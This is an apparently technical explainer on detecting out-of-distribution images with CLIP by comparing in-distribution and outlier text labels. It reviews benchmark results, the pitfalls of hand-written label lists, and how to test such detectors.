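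They show that either kind of uncertainty can occur without the other. Many ImageNet photos are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores separated these ID photos from images of unlisted classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. Some outliers, however, aren't ambiguous to the model. A small network trained only on the automobiles and trucks of CIFAR-10 was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. It had learned to tell automobiles from trucks, which didn't require features that would set dogs apart.

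This criticism applies to MSP over the ID labels but less so to p(in), because uncertainty about which ID label is correct doesn't lower the sum of the ID label probabilities.

Some experimental evidence supports this. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ImageNet photos with black-and-white sketches of the same classes, the AUROC of Ming and colleagues' score, which uses only ID labels, fell from 90.82% to 82.26%. The AUROC of Jiang and colleagues' own score, which uses the sum, fell from 94.21% to 93.59%. They attribute the difference to treating the ID labels as a whole, but their score also uses outlier labels, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the sum. A more direct comparison, on the ordinary photos and with the same labels, suggests that the sum itself adds little. Its AUROC was 93.76%, against 93.46% for the largest ID probability, and its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 28.19%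 against 27.48%.

The outlier labels also help with the criticism of features. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a detector that measures an image's distance from the ID classes in feature space. When they kept only the directions that best separated the ID images from a particular set of outliers, AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. They conclude that a detector can't find these directions from ID data alone. An outlier label supplies one. With a single label in each list and all vectors scaled to length 1,

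$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\sigma\big(s\,v\cdot(t_{\text{in}}-t_{\text{out}})\big)$$

so the score uses only the direction that separates the two texts and ignores everything else in the image vector. CLIP can also use features that a classifier of automobiles and trucks never had a reason to learn, because its training captions covered far more than the ID classes.

But in the same experiments, the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made detection worse on others. Li, Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "outlier" class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. They accept that an "anything else" class is the most natural fix, but only if its examples represent the outliers the classifier will encounter,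 which they consider unrealistic in applications such as autonomous driving.

They tested no score based on text labels, so the experiment doesn't show how badly a list of names would fail in the same situation. A long list takes almost no effort to write and can cover many more kinds of object than two classes of photographs. But the violin with a p(in) of 0.95 shows that the problem remains in principle.

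By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is an outlier depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, so a model of the ID images alone can't provide it. p(in) has the form of a comparison between ID and OOD, with the outlier labels standing in for everything that is OOD. This is the right comparison for images whose class is on one of the two label lists, which includes every image in the CIFAR test. For other images, p(in) depends on whether the outlier labels happen to resemble them more than the ID labels do.

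Even a complete list of labels would leave some errors. Li, Lu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of both ID images and outliers to estimate the best performance any detector could reach with those features. For ImageNet and a set of similar but unlisted classes, the AUROC was still more than five percentage points below perfect with the largest model they tried, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data. That model wasn't CLIP, but CLIP's score has a comparable limit. If the image encoder gives a pickup truck and an ordinary truck nearly the same vector, no choice of labels can separate them.

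## How well did the method perform in tests?

In 2021, Fort and colleagues tested the method on four pairings of datasets, using CLIP's ViT-B/32 model. They scored each pairing twice, first with only the ID names and then with outlier labels added.

| ID set | Outlier set | AUROC, ID names only | Added outlier labels | AUROC with both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | the ten CIFAR-10 names | 94.68% |
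| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | the 100 CIFAR-100 names | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05% | "number" | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90% | "number" | 99.95% |

AUROC rose in every row. The two entries of 94.68% are a single result, because swapping the two lists can't change the AUROC. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 94.8% and its conclusion as 94.7%.)

With only the CIFAR-100 class names, a random CIFAR-10 image scored as more in-distribution than a random CIFAR-100 image about 31% of the time. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names cut this error rate to about 5%. For the house numbers in SVHN, adding the single word "number" cut the rate from about 7% to 0.3% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set, and from about 3% to 0.05% with CIFAR-10.

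### An undefined baseline

Fort and colleagues don't explain how they computed the scores in the "ID names only" column. The scores can't be p(in), which equals 1 for every image when there are no outlier labels, although Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) describe this baseline in *COOkeD* as a sum of class probabilities. They are more likely to be MSP, since Fort and colleagues use it as the baseline for their other classifiers. The highest cosine similarity between the image and any ID name would also have worked.

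Later measurements don't settle whether the 2021 paper's results came from MSP. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues applied MSP to CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, which divides images into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 and is usually somewhat more accurate. They got 73.99% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is about what one would expect if the 69.49% also came from MSP. But they got only 82.19% for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, while the 2021 paper lists 93.05% with the weaker ViT-B/32. Differences in the text templates, image processing or score could explain part of this gap.

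How much of the improvement can be attributed to the outlier names depends on the baseline. If the baseline was MSP, the experiment both added the names and replaced the largest ID probability with the sum of the ID probabilities. Unlike the sum, MSP drops when CLIP splits probability between ID classes, and CIFAR-100 has many that are easy to confuse, including five kinds of tree. This could be one reason why the ID-only result is so much lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't report the effect of changing only the formula.

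The names probably still account for most of the gain, since the two formulas performed almost equally well in Jiang and colleagues' ImageNet test. Extra labels don't always help, since labels made by putting "the opposite of" before each ID name did worse than the ID names alone.

The right-hand column is similarly uncertain, because Fort later gave the same 94.68% for the difference between the best ID match and the best outlier match. Ge and colleagues list that difference as one of their own new scores, which would be odd if Ren and Lakshminarayanan had used it two years earlier.

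The sum and the difference can also give different results with the same labels. When Ge and colleagues separated dogs from other common objects in ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photos, AUROC was 95.90% with the sum and 99.94% with the difference. It would be a coincidence if both gave exactly 94.68% on CIFAR, so Fort may have reused the old figure.

### Names compared with training images

Fort and colleagues also tested other detectors on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The detectors had very different information to work with:

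| Detector | Images of the ID classes | Information about the outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ID names only | none | none | 69.49% |
| Best earlier method | CIFAR-100 training set | none | about 85% |
| Vision transformer, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 training set | one image per class | 88.73% |
| CLIP, both lists of names | none | ten names | 94.68% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 training set | none | 96.23% |
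| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 training set | one image per class | 98.70% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 training set | ten images per class | 99.46% |

CLIP with both label lists beat the best earlier method by almost ten points without training on any CIFAR images. But the earlier method had no information about the outliers, so the comparison doesn't show that CLIP was the better detector under equal conditions. With the ID names alone, CLIP was about 15 points worse.

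The fine-tuned vision transformer did better than CLIP and needed no advance information about the outliers. However, its 96.23% depends partly on a better scoring method than MSP. Fort and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the centre of the nearest ID class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. With MSP, the same network reached only 92.08%, which is below CLIP's result.

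The phrase "no information about the outliers" needs qualifying, because the vision transformer was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with thousands of categories, including many animals and vehicles. To test how much those labels helped, Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned a transformer pre-trained on images without labels. It reached 88.78%, compared with 93.05% for one pre-trained with labels, whose fine-tuning they stopped early so that both classified CIFAR-100 about equally well. The labels therefore seem to have added about four points, but even the version without them beat the previous best result.

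Giving CLIP the names of the ten outlier classes worked about as well as training a classifier on 30 to 100 outlier images without fine-tuning the transformer. The transformer's features stayed fixed, and only a linear classifier learned from the CIFAR-100 training set and the outlier images. AUROC was 93.25% with three images per outlier class and 95.73% with ten, compared with 94.68% for CLIP. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different training. It also doesn't apply to a fine-tuned transformer, which needed only one image per outlier class to outperform CLIP.

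CLIP outperformed the fine-tuned transformer on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. It scored 99.67% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution set and 99.95% with CIFAR-10, compared with the transformer's 97.80% and 99.58%. The outlier label "number" is close to ideal here because it describes every SVHN image, while few CIFAR images have any connection to numbers.

### How well do people do?

Fort and colleagues estimated human performance from their own trials. A program showed 20 images at a time, drawn with equal probability from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets, and the person clicked on every image that seemed to belong to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images. The AUROCs ranged from 95.67% to 96.14%, with a weighted average of 95.90%.

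This figure was measured somewhat differently from the others, because a click is a yes-or-no answer. For such answers, the AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images that the person clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images that they left alone. Someone who could also say how sure they were would probably get a higher AUROC. With this many images, chance could move the average by about 0.6 points in either direction, so the difference from the fine-tuned transformer's 96.23% means little. Fort and colleagues don't claim that 96% is the best a person can do.

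The person worked from the ten class names without looking at training images, so the comparable test for CLIP is the one with only the CIFAR-10 names, where it reached 89.17%. A person can see that a picture of a chair belongs to none of the ten classes. CLIP came close to the human result only when it was also given the 100 outlier names, including "chair". The comparison still somewhat favours the person, because a researcher who works with these datasets knows what else is likely to appear.

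### Errors and overlaps in the test images

Some of the mistakes in this test come from wrong labels in CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their fine-tuned transformer placed closest to the CIFAR-100 classes. The top two were a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer", and the team also found a tractor labelled "truck". CIFAR-100 has classes for all three, so a detector that accepts these images is right, but the test counts it as wrong.

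Other images, such as those of trucks and pickup trucks, have defensible labels but could belong to either dataset. The "automobile" class of CIFAR-10 and the "bus" class of CIFAR-100 also both contain many vans. Fort and colleagues conclude that this overlap limits the performance of any model.

We can estimate how much such images matter. Suppose a detector is otherwise perfect, but a fraction $f$ of the supposed outliers look exactly like ID images. It ranks those correctly only half the time, so

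$$\text{AUROC}=(1-f)\times1+f\times\tfrac12=1-\tfrac{f}{2}$$

If 1% of the CIFAR-10 images were like this, CLIP would lose half a point. More than 10% would have to be like this to explain its entire shortfall of 5.32 points.

The few-shot results suggest that the true share is much smaller. With 100 images per outlier class, the fine-tuned transformer reached 99.67%, so wrong labels and overlaps together can't have lowered its score by more than a third of a point. However, it could also have learned the dataset's labeling conventions from those images, for instance that CIFAR-10 labels a certain kind of van "automobile", which the words "automobile" and "bus" don't convey. The limit for a detector that has only names could therefore be well below 99.67%, and the human result, also based on names, is consistent with that.

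The errors on house numbers were of a different kind. The transformer had the most trouble rejecting 2s, 5s and 6s in a wavy typeface, which it placed near the worms in CIFAR-100. These digits were labelled correctly, although Fort and colleagues thought that some of them did look like worms.

All of these results are for ordinary images. Fort reported in 2022 that tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels of 128 CIFAR-10 images cut the CLIP method's AUROC from 94.68% to under 10%. Adaloglou et al. (2024), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that even CLIP models with billions of parameters failed to detect manipulated outliers.

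### The same pair of datasets in 2025

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested four detectors on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, all without outlier names. The first was CLIP with the ID names. The second was a linear probe, a single layer trained on top of CLIP's fixed image encoder. The third was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The fourth, their own method, averaged the class probabilities of the other three. The researchers used MSP as the score for all four and repeated the test with a version of the CIFAR-100 training set in which about 40% of the labels are wrong.

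| Detector | AUROC, clean training labels | AUROC, about 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ID names only | 73.99% | 73.99% |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 79.90% | 74.55% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | 83.16% | 71.56% |
| Average of all three | 84.32% | 78.00% |

Even the best of these is about ten points below the 2021 result with outlier names, although it used a newer CLIP model and 50,000 training images. On this test, knowing the names of the actual outlier classes helped more than the newer model and the training images combined. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say that knowing all the names "can be considered an unfair advantage", and they left the method out of their comparison.

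A detector can score higher than 84.32% without outlier names, as the fine-tuned transformer had already reached 96.23% in 2021. That network was much larger than a ResNet-18, was pre-trained on more categories, and used the Mahalanobis distance instead of MSP.

The second column shows an advantage of working from names. Wrong training labels lowered the ResNet-18's score by more than 11 points, to below CLIP's. CLIP's score couldn't change because it never used the training set.

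Larger CLIP models also help. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested Ming and colleagues' method, which uses only ID names, on three sizes of CLIP. Their results are averages over two outlier sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (small photos in 200 classes), so they aren't directly comparable with the figures above. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC rose from 68.75% for ViT-B/32 to 73.63% for ViT-B/16 and 80.09% for ViT-L/14. Combining the largest model with a linear probe and a ResNet-50, a bigger classifier than the ResNet-18, raised AUROC to 91.62%.

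They also tested the negative labels of Jiang and colleagues, which a program picks from WordNet without knowing what the outliers are. On the same average, these labels scored 72.75%, 70.10% and 72.14% for the three sizes of CLIP. Compared with using the ID names alone, this was four points better for the smallest model, but more than three points worse for the middle one and almost eight points worse for the largest.

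## What goes wrong when a person chooses the outlier labels?

For their main CIFAR tests, Fort and colleagues could use the other dataset's class names as outlier labels. Someone who builds a detector for real use has no such list and must choose the labels themselves. They may leave out an object that later appears, or pick a word that also describes an ID class. CLIP may also match a phrase to quite different images than a person would.

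### Knowing the outliers in advance

The earliest objection is to using the tested classes' own names as outlier labels. In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the work of Fort and colleagues as the closest to their own, but they call its assumption that someone supplies the outlier labels "not practical in real world scenarios". Their method starts with only the ID names and generates the other labels from each image.

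Fort and colleagues had already partly answered this by suggesting that users in some applications "might know" the names or descriptions of the outlier classes. Ge and colleagues go further and say such labels are generally easy to produce.

The operators of many systems probably do know what kinds of outliers to expect. Those who run a machine that sorts scanned invoices, for example, know that receipts, letters and blank pages will end up in the same tray. But in the CIFAR test, every outlier belonged to one of ten classes, CLIP had the correct name for all ten, and the list contained no names of things that never appeared. The AUROC of 94.68% is therefore close to a best-case result, in which the user has guessed every kind of outlier correctly.

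The answer also works least well for outliers that nobody anticipated, which is where detection matters most. A self-driving car, for example, needs to detect obstacles that nobody thought to list. If operators can name receipts in advance, they could add "receipt" as another class and wouldn't need an outlier detector to find them. Fort and colleagues are not alone in using advance knowledge, though. Esmaeilpour and colleagues note that many detection methods tune their parameters on a validation set drawn from the outlier data, which reveals more about the outliers than a list of names does.

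### Outliers that no label describes

Suppose the detector with the ID labels "cat" and "dog" and the outlier labels "truck" and "ship" receives a photo of a teapot. None of the labels fits, so all four cosines are low and nearly equal. The table shows the result at a logit scale of 100, before and after adding "teapot" to the outlier labels. The cosines are again invented.

| Label | List | Cosine | Probability, four labels | Probability with "teapot" |
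|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | ID | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.0001 |
| dog | ID | 0.19 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
| truck | outlier | 0.195 | 0.26 | 0.0001 |
| ship | outlier | 0.19 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |
| teapot | outlier | 0.29 | not in the list | 0.9997 |
| **p(in)** | | | **0.58** | **0.0002** |

With four labels and a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts the teapot, as it would have accepted the violin, and the system classifies it as a cat. If the cosine for "truck" had been 0.215 instead of 0.195, p(in) would have been 0.22 and the detector would have rejected the photo. Adding "teapot" to the outlier labels removes this uncertainty, but only for teapots. A related word such as "kettle" would probably help too, so the list doesn't need the exact name of every outlier.

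Ge and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 224 that belong to common categories, such as dogs, birds, cars and chairs, and 776 others, such as "cowboy hat" and "electric guitar". Their dog detector used half of the 118 dog breeds as ID labels and the 106 common classes other than dogs as outlier labels. They first tested it on images of the listed classes. They then tested whether it could tell the remaining breeds from the 776 other classes, none of which had a label in either list. They built and tested the car and person detectors the same way.

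The table gives the AUROCs on ImageNet-V2 for three scores: the softmax sum, the largest ID probability from the combined softmax, and the difference between the best ID match and the best outlier match.

| Detector | Test classes | Sum | Largest ID probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | listed | 95.90% | 99.45% | 99.94% |
| Dog | unlisted | 80.83% | 97.95% | 98.36% |
| Car | listed | 85.70% | 98.70% | 99.88% |
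| Car | unlisted | 48.85% | 97.29% | 92.72% |
| Person | listed | 75.67% | 99.75% | 99.97% |
| Person | unlisted | 41.04% | 64.36% | 71.72% |

Ge and colleagues conclude that the 2021 score doesn't work well outside the predefined classes. The table seems to support them strongly, since the sum does worse than guessing for unlisted cars and people. But there are two reasons to doubt the exact figures for the sum. One is that on the original ImageNet photos, the results for the sum and for MSP over the ID labels appear swapped relative to the other datasets. For cars and people, at least, both scores fall steeply on unlisted classes, so the direction of the result holds even if the rows are swapped.

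The other reason is the logit scale. The car detector had five ID labels, and the largest of five probabilities is always at least a fifth of their sum. At a scale of 100, changing a cosine by only 0.016 produces a factor of five, so the sum and the largest probability should rank most images similarly, and it is hard to see how one could reach 97% and the other 49%. At a scale near 1, the sum depends on the average cosine in each list, and a gap this large is possible. Ge and colleagues write their softmax without a scale and mention only that one can be applied, so the poor results may come partly from a low scale.

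The ID images in this test also came from unlisted classes, so the results don't isolate the effect of missing outlier labels. This matters most for the person detector, because ImageNet has only three classes of people (baseball players, grooms and scuba divers), and the label "groom" does little to help CLIP accept a scuba diver. Ge and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the low figures, which would then reflect incomplete ID labels more than incomplete outlier labels.

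The dog detector is the better test of coverage because an unlisted breed still resembles the listed ones. It lost less than two points with the better scores, even though none of the 776 outlier classes had a label. An incomplete list was good enough because most of those classes look nothing like a dog, but it may not be enough for wolves and foxes, which resemble dogs.

The same experiment also tested a score that used only the largest outlier probability, and its results help to explain this. AUROC for the dog detector fell from 99.23% on listed classes to 70.67% on unlisted ones, and for the car detector from 94.49% to 36.51%. Ge and colleagues point out that an unlisted outlier needn't resemble any of the outlier labels. An electric guitar, for example, gets a low probability for every dog breed, but it doesn't get a high probability for any outlier label either. The result for cars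 is worse than guessing, presumably because a car resembles the outlier labels for buses more than a cowboy hat resembles any outlier label.

### Labels that overlap in meaning

The two lists can overlap in meaning without sharing a word, as with "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100 and "truck" in CIFAR-10. Suppose that a photo of a pickup, which is an ID image, has a cosine of 0.28 for "pickup truck" and 0.275 for "truck", and that the other labels are too far below to count. The ID label is the better match, but

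$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{27.5}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}}\approx0.62$$

A clear photo of a dog scored 0.9995 in the earlier example, so a threshold of 0.9 would accept the dog and reject the pickup. An ordinary truck with the two cosines reversed would score 0.38. The order is still correct, but a 0.005 change in a cosine, for instance from a different camera angle, is enough to upset it.

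Deleting "truck" from the outlier labels would make the detector less likely to reject pickups, but it would then wrongly accept ordinary trucks. An ordinary truck would match "pickup truck" better than any other label in either list, giving a p(in) close to 1. Changing the labels alone can't solve this, because the two classes are similar.

Ge and colleagues ran into the same trade-off with a narrower detector, for terriers. About half of ImageNet's 23 terrier breeds served as ID labels, and the difficult outliers were the 95 breeds of dog that aren't terriers. They first used only common objects as outlier labels and then added the names of the 95 breeds. These are the AUROCs for the difference score:

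| Test | Common objects only | With the 95 other breeds added |
|---|---|---|
| Listed terriers against other dogs | 90.72% | 97.58% |
| Unlisted terriers against other dogs | 87.67% | 93.27% |
| Unlisted terriers against the 776 rare classes | 99.95% | 94.80% |

The added names helped tell terriers from other dogs, although they were again the names of the tested classes. But they made it harder to tell unlisted terriers from things like guitars. A terrier whose breed is missing from the ID labels may match another dog's name better than the name of any listed terrier, and it then looks like an outlier. When the score was the largest ID probability, the added names changed the results much less. The result for listed terriers against other dogs rose from 90.51% to 92.05%, and the result for unlisted terriers against the rare classes fell from 99.92% to 99.74%.

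A broad outlier label can include an ID class. For example, a developer might add "animal" to the outlier labels of a dog detector to cover other animals, such as foxes and fish, but the label also describes dogs. If a dog photo has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.26 with "animal", its p(in) falls to 0.88, and a photo of an unusual breed or pose could score much lower.

Broad outlier labels do little harm when they exclude the ID classes. In the terrier experiment, general outlier labels such as "bird" and "boat" gave an AUROC of more than 99% against listed common objects. Replacing them with specific names such as "robin" and "canoe", while keeping the specific ID names, raised the difference score for listed terriers against other dogs only from 90.36% to 90.72%. The broad label "number" in the 2021 tests probably worked well because it also excluded the ID classes.

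Ambiguous words are harder to notice, because the person who writes the list has only one meaning in mind. In a detector for water birds, the outlier label "crane", meant for construction machinery in the background, could match a heron quite well and lower its p(in). "Construction crane" is safer. A quick way to find ambiguous labels is to run the ID images through CLIP and see which outlier labels receive the most probability.

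### Why "the opposite of" doesn't work

If we don't know what the outliers will be, we might describe them as whatever the ID classes are not. Fort and colleagues tried this by putting "the opposite of" before each ID class name and using the resulting phrases as outlier labels.

| ID set | Outlier set | ID names only | With "the opposite of" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49% | 61.37% |
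| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17% | 71.89% |

The new labels made detection worse in both directions, by 8 and 17 points. (The two results differ because each direction now uses its own labels, so the symmetry between the lists no longer applies.)

We can see why by assuming that the added phrase hardly changes a label's meaning for CLIP. Suppose that it lowers the label's cosine by the same small amount $\delta$ for every name and every image. Then

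$$\text{LSE}_{\text{out}}=\text{LSE}_{\text{in}}-s\delta,\qquad \Delta=s\delta$$

In the extreme case, all images get the same score and the AUROC is 50%. The real results are above 50%, so the phrase must affect some images more than others, but they are closer to 50% than the AUROC from the ID names alone.

Research on negation suggests that this assumption is roughly true. It deals with words such as "no" and "not", so it applies to "the opposite of" only by analogy. That phrase is odd even for a person, since a truck has no obvious opposite. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports a four-option multiple-choice test on which most models scored no more than slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. The highest score was 39%, by the original CLIP on photos from the COCO dataset. Neither the fine-tuned versions of CLIP (NegCLIP and ConCLIP) nor the newer models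 SigLIP and AIMV2 improved on it.

The likely cause is the training data, since captions usually mention what a picture contains and seldom what it lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions contain negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) says that the negated captions in CLIP's training data often don't match their images. So although the training data paired the word "dog" with pictures of dogs many times, it gave CLIP little opportunity to learn that "no dog" should match pictures without dogs.

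CLIP seems to register negation to some extent. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the text encoder that process it. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found a direction in CLIP's vector space associated with negation. Adjusting CLIP's representations along this direction made it respond better to queries such as "a plain blue shirt with no logos" without fine-tuning. *Not Just What's There* also leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged and adds separate components for negation, because fine-tuning could damage what CLIP has already learned.

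Sammani and colleagues also argue that the usual retrieval tests can't reliably show whether a model understands negation, and they use multimodal language models as judges instead. Some of the reported gains from fine-tuning may therefore be misleading.

Even if CLIP understood negation perfectly, negated labels would make p(in) very low for ID images too. Suppose CLIP had 100 ID labels and a negated version of each, with a cosine of 0.28 for every true description of an image and 0.19 for every false one. A dog photo would match "dog", but it would also match "not a cat", "not a truck" and 97 other negated labels, so its p(in) would be about 0.01. An outlier would match all 100 negated labels and none of the ID labels, for a p(in) of about 0.0001. The dog photo would still score higher than the outlier, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject every image. A single label meaning "none of these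 100 things" would avoid this, but CLIP would have to understand a far more complicated sentence. Ge and colleagues leave open how to use negation effectively.

### Would a longer list solve the problem?

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding thousands of words to the outlier label set makes up for the ones a person leaves out, using CLIP and several similar models. Open-set recognition is the closely related task of recognising known classes and rejecting unknown ones.

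Their basic test runs each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the model twice, first with all 1,000 class names in the list and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer is wrong. A good confidence score is high for the correct answers from the first run and low for the wrong answers from the second. With CLIP and MSP, AUROC was 79.7%. A threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers had a precision of 46.2%, from which we calculate that it also accepted about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong answers.

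They then added names from WordNet that were related to the ImageNet classes. An added name could share a grandparent category with an ImageNet class but not a direct parent. As the list grew, the models classified fewer images correctly and became worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that testing against an entire vocabulary of nouns may not be feasible.

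Only part of this result carries over to outlier labels. Miller and colleagues treated the added names as more classes to recognise, so choosing one counted as a mistake. It is also a mistake for an outlier detector when the photo shows a known class, because the detector could reject an ID image. But an outlier detector should match photos of unknown classes to the added names. The loss of accuracy is therefore a reason to be wary of long lists, while the worse separation isn't direct evidence against them. Jiang and colleagues found that AUROC improved slightly when they went from 1,000 to 50,000 random words, so the choice of words probably matters more than their number.

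In another experiment, Miller and colleagues used added labels only for rejection. They generated random strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", and rejected an image if one of these strings was its best match. The table gives the counts for CLIP.

| Random strings added | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31,023 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 29,961 | 41,428 |
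| 2,500 | 28,657 | 35,092 |

With 2,500 meaningless strings as outlier labels, CLIP rejected almost 30% of the images whose name was missing from the list, but also lost about 8% of its correct answers. So a label can help detect outliers without describing them. A hand-written list should do clearly better than the same number of meaningless strings to justify the effort of writing it.

The strings helped less than these counts suggest. For some models, they mainly removed wrong answers that already had low confidence, which a threshold would have caught anyway. At a precision of 95%, the share of correct answers CLIP could keep fell from 3.4% without the strings to 1.6% with 2,500 of them. How well a string works is also hard to predict. Miller and colleagues report that "awy" was unusually effective with ImageBind, another model that compares images with text, and suggest future work on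 what such labels have in common.

### Images that CLIP matches poorly with words

A careful list of outlier labels can still fail if CLIP doesn't connect the ID names with the ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that researchers mostly test CLIP-based detectors on ordinary photos of objects, which CLIP handles well. They therefore added two less familiar datasets, PatternNet (satellite images sorted by type of land or landmark) and DTD (close-up textures sorted by descriptive terms). In each, some classes were ID and the others were near-OOD.

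The table compares CLIP ViT-B/16, which uses only the ID names, with two classifiers trained on the ID images. The AUROC values are for near-OOD detection with MSP as the score.

| Classifier | Satellite: accuracy | Satellite: AUROC | Textures: accuracy | Textures: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ID names | 70.12% | 72.50% | 55.76% | 59.63% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-18 | 99.78% | 94.91% | 79.46% | 71.53% |
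| Linear probe on CLIP | 99.59% | 96.32% | 83.70% | 80.74% |

The linear probe classified almost every satellite image correctly using the same image vectors as CLIP with names. The vectors must therefore contain the information needed to separate the classes, and the loss comes from using text to find it. More careful wording might recover some of the difference, but a person would need labelled images to find out which wording works.

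Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested automatically selected outlier labels on these images, using Jiang and colleagues' negative labels, but didn't test hand-chosen ones. Compared with Ming and colleagues' score, which uses only ID names, the added labels lowered near-OOD AUROC from 71.85% to 65.85% on satellite images and from 61.84% to 55.03% on textures. They raised far-OOD AUROC from 86.81% to 98.49% on satellite images and from 86.91% to 90.67% on textures.

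A plausible reason is that outlier labels for ordinary objects help detect ordinary photos as OOD, even when the ID images are unusual, but don't help distinguish one type of land from another when CLIP's scores don't clearly favor one name. A person who knew the names of the other land types could add them, but CLIP would probably match them to the images as poorly as it matches the ID names.

### When is a hand-written list defensible?

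A hand-written list makes most sense when only a limited range of things can reach the camera and the operators know that range from experience. The expected outliers should also have common visual names and look clearly different from the ID classes. The invoice sorter comes close to meeting these conditions. A wildlife camera that should accept one species of deer and reject its relatives doesn't, even if the operators can name every species in the forest. Where an unnamed outlier could cause serious harm, the list should supplement another safeguard.

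The developers then have to test the list on outliers they didn't use to write it. As with outlier exposure, they have to hold back whole classes, because if "truck" is on the list, new photos of trucks only test whether CLIP can match trucks to that label.

The data split in Fort and colleagues' bacteria experiments would also work for developing and testing a label list. The ID classes were ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011. The researchers used sixty kinds discovered between 2011 and 2016 as validation outliers to select a model, and sixty discovered after 2016 as test outliers. This imitates real use, where new outliers appear after the developers have finished. For a label list, the developers could revise the wording as often as they like on one set of outlier classes, then measure the result once on another. If they change the list after seeing the test results, they need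 new test classes.

Developers with few outlier images can also remove labels temporarily, much as Miller and colleagues removed the correct class name. Let $G$ be a group of related outlier labels, such as "truck" and "automobile". The score without that group is

$$p_{-G}(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p(\text{in}\mid x)}{1-\sum_{j\in G}p_j}$$

For the teapot photo, removing "teapot" raises the score from 0.0002 back to 0.58. In practice, it is safer to recompute the softmax from the logits, since the denominator can be very close to zero. Calculating this score for images of trucks and automobiles, then for every other group, gives an estimate of how the detector handles unlisted outliers. Related labels have to be removed together, because a truck image may still match "automobile" when "truck" is missing.

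The ID images need checking class by class. With 100 classes of equal size, a threshold that rejects 5% of all ID images could be rejecting every image from five of the classes, and the overall rate would still look normal. An overlap between an ID label and an outlier label, such as "truck" and "pickup truck", causes this kind of error. It also helps to record CLIP's accuracy on each ID class, since a low value suggests that the ID names don't fit the images.

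The developers should report results for listed and unlisted outliers separately, as Ge and colleagues do in their tables, because an average depends mostly on how many of each the test contains. They should also test the same images with no outlier labels. In the "opposite of" experiment, Fort and colleagues measured 71.89% with the extra labels, which would have looked like a modest success if they hadn't also measured 89.17% without them.

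## Can outliers be detected without a person naming them?

Without a hand-written list of outlier labels, a detector can score images with the ID labels alone, generate outlier labels from each image, or use a list that a language model writes from the ID names.

### Using only the ID labels

Ming and colleagues call their score Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). It is the largest softmax probability over the $K$ ID labels:

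$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_{i}\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine between the image and label $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature. This is MSP with an important change to the temperature, which Ming and colleagues set to 1 in most of their experiments. That corresponds to a logit scale of 1 instead of the released model's 100.

At that temperature all the probabilities are nearly equal. With 100 labels, each gets about 1%, and in one experiment the threshold was about 0.011. The score can still rank images well, and a first-order approximation shows what it measures:

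$$\log S_{\text{MCM}}\approx-\log K+\frac{\max_i s_i-\bar{s}}{\tau}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average cosine over all ID labels. MCM therefore measures how far the best label stands above the average one.

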